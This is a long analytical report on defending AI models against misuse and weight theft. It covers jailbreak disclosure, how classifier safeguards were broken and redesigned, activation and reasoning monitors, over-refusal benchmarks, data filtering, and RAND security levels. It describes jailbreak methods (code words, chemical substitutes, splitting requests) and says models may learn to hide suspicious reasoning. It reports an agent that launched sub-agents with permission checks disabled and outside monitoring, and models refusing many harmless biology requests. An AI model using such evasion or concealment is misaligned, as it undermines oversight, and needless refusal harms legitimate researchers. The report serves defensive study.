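Amazon's researchers could contact Anthropic directly, and their chief executive could contact the treasury secretary, but most people who find a jailbreak can do neither. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude them from their programmes for reporting other security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

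Developers may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since acknowledging a report could make it harder to deny later that they knew of the danger. Google gives a different reason, that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

It isn't clear that the non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties allow someone who finds a weakness to warn a second company whose model shares it. The developer also judges how severe each finding is, even though it looks better if the findings are rated as minor.

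After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, on much looser terms than its biology programme. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though the company doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser terms to outside pressure rather than to any difference in risk, and want them extended to other dangerous domains. Biology may justify somewhat more secrecy, since a dangerous answer about a pathogen stays dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak. But this is only a reason to withhold the answers, not to hide that somebody obtained them.

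Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals for developers follow this distinction. Non-disclosure agreements would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed, and could always inform governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their grading rules and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. They would accept reports all year, across many kinds of harm, and regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with one another. The Frontier Model Forum already has an information-sharing agreement for its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use it.

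In the longer term, they would hand most of this to an independent clearing house. It would check who the submitters are, grade each jailbreak by one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. A limited embargo would give developers time to respond. Afterwards, the finder could publish and collect a bounty funded jointly by the developers. The clearing house would also release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models. In June, such a body could have given Anthropic and the government the same severity grade on the same day.

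The clearing house would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, but developers don't have to respond to the reports. The process for software also depends on the maker being able to repair the product before the embargo ends. A jailbreak that works on a closed model may also work on an open-weight one, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. For those jailbreaks, the clearing house would have to decide how much, if anything, it could safely publish.

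## When should a failed safeguard be repaired, and when replaced?

When somebody reports a jailbreak, the developer can retrain its safeguards to block that technique or change how the safeguards work. Retraining is quicker and often sufficient. It fails when a safeguard lacks the information it needs to tell a harmful exchange from a harmless one, because more training examples don't supply it.

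Suppose a classifier checks only the model's answers, and an attacker gets the model to refer to a dangerous chemical as a food flavouring, so that the answer reads like a recipe. The developer can train the classifier to block such answers, but it will start blocking real recipes too, and the attacker can use gardening terms instead. If false positives rise after each patch, or the same attack keeps working in new disguises, the developer should suspect that the safeguard's design is at fault.

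| What testers find | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| One trick gets through, but close variations don't | Gap in the training examples | Retrain on the trick and variations of it |
| Undisguised requests on one topic get through | The written rules omit the topic or describe it badly | Rewrite the rules and retrain |
| Text still reaches the user after the classifier flags it | Ordinary software error | Fix the software |
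| New variations keep working after each retraining | The safeguard lacks information it needs | Change what it reads |
| The patch works but blocks many harmless requests | Badly set threshold, or too little information | Retune, then redesign if that fails |

Government testers found weaknesses in 2025 that called for both repair and replacement. Anthropic patched its safeguards against a single trick, falsely claiming that human review had taken place, but restructured them after the testers found a universal jailbreak that belonged to a larger class of attacks.

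A single report rarely shows which kind of failure it is, but testers can find out by varying the attack after the patch. The *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends turning each jailbreak into a reusable template and testing it in combination with others. Without such tests, a high blocking rate for one technique, like the one Anthropic reported for its Fable 5 patch, doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

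False positives alone are weaker evidence of a design flaw, because tuning can sometimes fix them. The prototype in the first bounty refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then wrote many more rules describing harmless requests, trained on more varied examples and reset the blocking thresholds. Refusals fell to about 1.74% of traffic in a version covering the same weapons topics. A version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Both versions kept the original design, with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

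### What attackers found in the first classifiers

In automated tests, the retuned chemical-weapons version stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals. In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

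The most successful methods included codes and harmless substitutes for the names of chemicals. The government testers also used codes and substitutions, and broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. Cunningham and colleagues tested the classifiers further and found two broad families of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, such as a computer program, and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example with code words that the user set up in the question.

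Both families exploited a design in which the input classifier read only the question and the output classifier read only the answer, so a user could split the harm between them. Anthropic could have trained the output classifier to recognise one set of code words, but a user can invent new ones for every conversation.

These attacks often made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Because the loss of capability varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues thought attackers could probably find disguises that did less damage. Developers can't count on this loss for protection, because 2026 research cited by the *AI Security Leaderboard* found that it disappears as models become more capable.

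### How Anthropic changed the design

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the question, then keeps checking the answer together with the question as the model writes. Reading both can reveal that an innocent-looking recipe is harmful, for example when the user's message has defined "flavouring" as something else.

Human red-teamers attacked both designs in the eight-question test described earlier. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

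The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now read every answer. To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one costs about a third as much, checks everything and passes on roughly 10% of exchanges. Compared with using the larger classifier on everything, the cost is

1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a false alarm leads only to a second check. Newer underlying models and better engineering reduced compute further, and the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone.

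The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses activations that the main model has already computed. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

estimated chance of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

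The probe's training labels apply to whole conversations, but it has to score an answer for harm before the model has finished writing it. Suppose two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%, though nothing in it is harmful. Anthropic therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's score was highest. The probe could then give the opening a low score and raise it when the harm appeared. Anthropic also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't set off a false alarm.

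The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The decision on those exchanges uses a weighted score, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The combination works better than either part alone, partly because the two make more independent errors than a pair of ordinary classifiers does, and defence in depth depends on that independence.

### What the redesign achieved

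| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage system | Final system with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, relative to the old design | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 in 695,000 queries | 2 in 226,000 | 5 in 569,000 | 1 in 198,000 |
| Rate per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

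Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the version published in 2025.

Most of the drop in false positives came before the redesign. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The redesign therefore reduced refusals by about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

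The newer design is probably harder to break, though the final system's result is weak evidence on its own. At the old design's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together provide better evidence. All of them check questions and answers together, and testers found eight vulnerabilities in them, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between tests, so the redesign may not account for the whole difference.

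Nor did the redesign make the classifiers unbreakable, since the version that experts outside the bounty fully broke was the two-stage system.

### Monitors that read activations or reasoning

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe by itself, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming. Attacks got past the best version about 1.4% of the time, only slightly more often than they got past a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the probe selected which exchanges the classifier checked, the two together stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation.

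The probe has one known weakness, which is that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The test also used recorded attacks, which could not adapt to the probe. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its final answer, but this test could not confirm that because nobody in it was trying to manipulate those states. The people who attacked the final system could adapt, but a classifier backed up the probe in that system, so their attacks did not test the probe alone.

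Another kind of monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends these monitors because hidden reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style, so it may still be in plain language when an attacker has told the model to encode its answer. The *Leaderboard* gives no separate test result for them. A developer who penalises suspicious reasoning in training may teach the model to conceal it. Baker and colleagues studied this problem in research that the *Leaderboard* cites.

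### What safeguards cost legitimate biology

A low overall refusal rate can mask frequent refusals for a small group of users. If one conversation in 500 concerned biology close to what is dangerous, and the safeguards blocked a quarter of those, they would block only 0.05% of all conversations.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio's benchmark, measures the burden on biologists more directly. It tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by specialists, repeating each prompt ten times. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless but often touch on risky subjects.

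Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest share of any model, while DeepSeek-V3.1, at the other extreme, refused 5.6%. But Claude also answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, the lowest share of any model, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated in subjects close to the dangerous ones, so a virologist would encounter them much more often than an ecology student.

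Developers can sometimes block more dangerous prompts without blocking many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Google's service began blocking requests before they reached Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of dangerous prompts refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts answered changed by at most about two percentage points. Over the same period, refusals of dangerous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. SecureBio concludes that safeguards need frequent testing after release.

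In BioTIER, most of the 52 models also answered every prompt on one dangerous topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name. That topic accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. The prompts weren't jailbreaks, so the most likely cause is a gap in the rules or training examples, which developers could probably close without a new design.

A more recent comparison of 13 models, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), suggests that strict refusals remain unusual. The Beam model refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts, the second-highest rate, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. BioTIER records whether a model gives the substance of what the user asked for, not whether the answer is correct.

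### Different rules for verified users

A vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same request, so a classifier that reads only the text can't tell them apart. With trusted access, a developer checks users' identities and institutions, then applies looser rules to those who pass.

Marshall and colleagues designed BioTIER's categories for such a system:

| Category | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
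|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted biosecurity evaluators |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Harmless and closely related biology | 144 | Everybody |

Under this scheme, verified researchers could get answers to more than a third of the prompts that a public model should refuse. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still listed identity checks and access based on a user's circumstances as experimental or proposed. Anthropic now uses trusted access for its Mythos models.

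Verifying users reliably is difficult, and it hinders legitimate users, particularly those without a well-known institution behind them. Anyone who steals or borrows a verified account also gets the looser rules. BioTIER can test whether a public model refuses the right requests, but a red team would have to test separately how many impostors would pass the identity check.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

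A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. Before training, the developer removes documents from the data that keyword lists and classifiers flag. The effect carries over to any copy of the model.

The best-known result for language models comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered a model's training documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Attackers had to fine-tune the filtered model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) to restore the lost ability. A few hundred steps are often enough to undo refusal training or "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after a model has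 acquired it.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ten thousand steps of fine-tuning would cost an attacker less than $100 in computing time, so requiring that many steps is not a strong barrier. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

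Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. One test measured the correlation between a model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by almost the same amount either way. Filtering therefore removed more of the unwanted ability as models grew, with little effect on their ability with other proteins.

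Most of the effect, however, came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, and for the other families it was small or uncertain. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins also restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger models, but the largest model tested had three billion parameters.

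An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered language model. O'Brien and colleagues' model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a document containing the answer. Models that search the web could find such documents themselves, although a model that knows little about a subject may search less well.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has worked best when developers removed material on a whole scientific field, and has done less to limit narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. It may be especially hard to apply to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective.

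A related method avoids some of the loss to legitimate users. During training, the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters, which it can delete before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run then produces two models. The developer could give the complete model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else.

### Training a model to resist tampering

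In some forms of tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the fine-tuning recovers as little of the dangerous ability as possible.

Developers of such methods often report that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack these methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap for jailbreak defences once attackers adapted to them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Many methods also train the model against a narrow range of attacks, so an attacker may succeed by changing a setting or using another kind of modification.

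Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks and starting earlier, while the model is still learning most of what it knows. They leave open whether any such method can create a meaningful barrier, since an attacker may be able to run even thousands of training steps in minutes for tens of dollars. The cost of training a similar model from scratch also limits how much protection a safeguard can give, because an attacker will do that if it is cheaper than removing the safeguard.

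Developers rarely test for this weakness. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before releasing it.

### New safeguards, or known ones everywhere?

FAR.AI believes that developers could prevent many current failures with methods they already know. The *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends several layers:

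- separate filters for inputs and outputs, which should handle common codes and take the earlier conversation into account
- monitors of the model's activations and, where available, its reasoning
- training that teaches the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
- tests that combine several jailbreak techniques

The weak point of Anthropic's first design was its use of separate input and output filters. FAR.AI's condition that the output filter also read the earlier conversation partly solves this problem, because a filter that sees the question along with the answer does much the same job as an exchange classifier. A developer that adopted separate filters without this condition would repeat Anthropic's mistake.

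The results for existing models support FAR.AI's view, since the two models that withstood its fixed attacks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have such layers. Gemini's improvement on BioTIER shows that a company can strengthen a released model within weeks. But deploying known methods well takes time, and FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of testing and improvement.

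The case for new safeguards is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can run without most of FAR.AI's layers. Maiwald and colleagues call protecting these models an unsolved problem, and Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical questions about it. On BioTIER, the best open-weight model refused 47.1% of the dangerous prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Some of these answers may be wrong or too shallow to help an attacker. But open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so better answers will probably follow.

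The two sides are therefore mostly right about different models. For a closed model with weak safeguards, copying a competitor's layered safeguards would stop easy attacks sooner than waiting for a new invention. Experts can still break the best of those layers, so the leading developers will need further redesigns. Open-weight developers have no comparably strong design to copy. Filtering their training data is worthwhile if it delays people who lack the skill or data to reverse it, but in the published tests, reversing it cost less than $100 for anyone who had both.

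## When does securing the weights matter more than stronger safeguards?

A closed model keeps its safeguards only while its developer controls every copy of the weights. Anyone who steals the weights in effect has an open-weight model. Securing the weights therefore matters more than strengthening safeguards when the most dangerous attackers can steal a model and couldn't soon download an equally capable one.

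### Why most safeguards don't survive theft

A thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids the classifiers, account checks and monitoring, and researchers have repeatedly found that further training removes its refusals. Filtering the training data and training a model to resist tampering have so far created little extra work for a skilled attacker.

Once the weights are stolen, the developer also can't see what the thief asks, ban an account or block a new jailbreak. A stolen copy of Claude Fable 5.1 would be as useful to an attacker as one of Mythos 5.1, because the two have the same weights.

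In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the best-known study of weight theft, points out that training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, while running a large model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At half a cent, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief would still need suitable chips and some knowledge of machine learning, which would hold back many novices but not a state or a large criminal group.

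### RAND's attackers and security levels

Developers now take their vocabulary for weight security from Nevo's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND, an American research organisation. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights) in nine categories.

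| Category | Attack vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a "zero-day", a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about |
| Misusing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | A backdoor in a security product |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training another model on the model's answers |
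| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Inferring secrets from a computer's electricity use |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Strong protection against one category of attack may do nothing against another. For example, encryption on a company's network doesn't stop an employee with full access from taking a bribe.

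RAND also sorted attackers into five classes and had experts rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector was for each class. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The experts disagreed more about the strongest attackers, whose methods are mostly secret. They were also very uncertain about the AI-specific attacks.

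Each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to one class of attacker and builds on the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
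| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Specially planned facilities, hardware and workforce |

The top two levels differ mainly in how much a state will spend on one target. The leading institutions can carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. *Threat Model*, a companion to a proposed SL5 standard, compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

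Insiders first become part of the threat at SL3, and Nevo uses arithmetic to show why they are hard to guard against. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and each has an independent 98% chance of never leaking them. The chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With ten such employees, it falls to about 18%. RAND therefore wants companies to reduce the number of people who can read the weights and to give everyone else an interface that lets them use the model without copying it.

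RAND's lists of measures are estimates of the minimum needed, and RAND explicitly doesn't offer them as a compliance standard. Two competent assessors could place the same company at different levels.

### Where the leading developers stand

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Stein-Perlman compared four companies' claims about their security. He thought their models at the time needed SL3, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them.

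| Company | Claim in 2025 | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but it excluded too many insiders |
| OpenAI | Had "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | Credible but too low |
| xAI | Could stop a motivated non-state attacker | Very implausible |

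Anthropic's exclusion covered employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The company added this exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard. Stein-Perlman objected that many outsiders can hack an employee's account, so a company that is vulnerable to its employees is also vulnerable to those outsiders.

The company's position had changed little by August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security practitioner's reading of the company's report, notes that sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days remain out of scope. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, could stop them. It lists ten controls, including hardware security keys, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a ban on unapproved programs. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten, and readers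 can't tell which six.

On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully" at that level (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters couldn't verify the Financial Times' account.

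An assessor without internal access could easily misjudge whether a company meets SL3. But Anthropic's own report supports the more important finding that the company can't reliably keep out a capable state. The report also makes Rosen's remark plausible, because RAND counts insiders among the threats at SL3, while Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders.

### Break-ins and leaks so far

RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. More recent intrusions at closed developers show how outsiders can get part of the way:

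- In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.
- In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, then open only to selected organisations. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out and says nobody reached the weights.
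- In July 2026, the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts. It reached the company's internal code and proposed a harmless change as proof, according to Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*.

None of these accounts mentions stolen weights. That is only weak evidence that no state has stolen any, because a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They then broke into more than 200 of these organisations and went undetected for about 14 months.

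### Progress towards the highest level

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls and aims for protection against attacks by states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan for them years in advance. If a developer waits until attackers would spend a billion dollars to steal its model, it will be too late to build a data centre secure enough to protect it.

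The standard is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research. *Threat Model* notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the protection may arrive after the models that most need it, even if work on the standard stays on schedule.

Developers' commitments are less definite. In 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies Stein-Perlman discussed that said it wanted to protect future models against states, and he saw no credible plan for doing so. The highest level Google DeepMind planned was SL4, and only for models that could fully automate AI research.

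The main obstacle to better security is that it would slow research. Rosen says that companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict employees' access. Stein-Perlman thought that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would then pull ahead. He wanted companies to try to raise their security together. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require stronger security.

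### What red-teaming can test

RAND's higher security levels require more demanding red-teaming. SL2 calls for outside reviews and a bug bounty. SL3 adds continuous penetration testing, attempts to enter the buildings, and testing by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code. This team also tests what a malicious employee could do.

RAND advises companies at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access. A tester can therefore start with a working employee account and try to reach the weights. A company can also plant a decoy weights file, then measure how far the testers get, how quickly someone notices and whether the limits on outgoing data stop them from copying the file out. This tests the inner defences even if the outer ones would stop most testers.

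AI agents that work inside a company need similar tests, because they can act as insiders. In an incident Anthropic disclosed in August, an employee's agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, on computers with very sensitive resources. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor its sub-agents, and staff discovered them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. Earlier in the year, an employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

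Red-teaming can't reproduce everything a state might do. A contractor can't blackmail an engineer, spend five years working undercover or compromise a supplier that serves thousands of other companies. It also lacks a state's stock of zero-days, which the state has often already bought and can use on one more target at little extra cost. In Kaur's terms, an ordinary penetration test has a low chance of breaking even a system that a state could enter, so a clean result is little evidence of SL4 or SL5 security. A successful attack is much more informative, because if a start-up can take over employees' accounts, a state very probably can too. Hacktron's test doesn't show whether either could get from there to the weights, though.

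AI models may make these tests better. An American official said that Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies, according to AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. A developer can test its own network with its strongest model before anyone else has a comparable one. But Hacktron used Claude tools in its break-in, so attackers can benefit from AI models too.

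### Copying abilities without touching the weights

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. RAND lists distillation among its attack vectors, but locked storage and limits on employees' access do nothing to stop it, because the competitor doesn't need the weights.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies attributed large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to six companies (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Anthropic said that month that it had disrupted several such efforts (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian,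 Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they clearly improve another model at coding, cyberattacks or biology. It defends against these attacks by changing its public service. To make transcripts less useful for training, Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning before showing it. For Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of what the main model writes between uses of software tools.

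Anthropic tested these defences by training models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains from distillation for coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says companies can also buy other customers' conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct collection.

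Stronger misuse safeguards should help a little when someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. If a classifier blocks an answer about weapons, that answer can't become training data for the copy. But the classifier won't stop someone from collecting ordinary programming answers, and a copy that learns to program well from them may also become better at cyberattacks.

Anthropic expects that stealing its weights will become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. A developer that strengthens only the defences on its public service may therefore push some of its most capable opponents towards theft.

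### The case for putting weights first

A developer can fix a jailbreak, as Anthropic did within weeks for Fable 5, but it can't take back stolen weights. Nevo argues that a model able to help with something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a more capable one, so the theft remains serious.

States are the most likely to steal model weights, but Stein-Perlman warns that a state could then sell or publish them, or store them so badly that others steal them. An extremist with no hacking skill could then use a model that only an intelligence service had been able to steal. Stein-Perlman criticises developers for not addressing this possibility when they claim that extremists can't steal their models.

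Competition between countries may be another reason to put securing weights first. If a rival can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, the AI's developer has no lead that would give it time to work on safety. Harjas concludes that America shouldn't let its companies push AI further until they can keep out state hackers. This follows only if a pause would preserve the lead, and it might not if rivals kept advancing on their own. Stein-Perlman draws the more modest conclusion that weight theft is a much larger problem than misuse through a company's own service.

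### The case against

Most people who misuse AI can't break into a data centre. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over about eight months, including cyberattacks, scams, influence campaigns and biological misuse. All of them involved people trying to use Claude itself, so even perfect weight security would have stopped none of them. The sample is biased, since Anthropic can't observe anyone who uses a stolen model, but it shows that misuse through ordinary access already happens.

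Theft also gains an attacker less if an equally capable model will soon be free to download. The estimates of that delay have become shorter:

| Source of the estimate | Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group, 2024 | Various tasks | About 5 to 22 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro against Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
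| Anthropic's assessment, September 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 against Mythos | About 4 months, if measured from Mythos Preview |

AISI cautioned that its 2026 result didn't show whether open-weight models would also match the later jump in cyber ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In September, however, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

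The four-month figure is inferred from dates. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3 was available by mid-August. "Mythos-class" is a loose description, and the lag would be shorter if Anthropic meant Mythos 5, which it released in June. A reasonable current estimate for cyber abilities is therefore four to seven months, a range that includes AISI's other comparison. These tests didn't measure the lag in biology, which could be different.

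If open-weight models lag five months behind closed ones, stealing a closed model on the day of its release saves an attacker about five months of waiting. A criminal group might not think this worth a difficult break-in, though a state at war might. If the open-weight model has weak safeguards, it is also almost as easy for the attacker to use as a stolen one.

Stein-Perlman considers misuse through a company's own service a fairly small problem, partly because attackers can use open-weight models instead. The availability of those models also reduces the harm from stealing a released model, but not from stealing one that is far ahead of anything available to the public.

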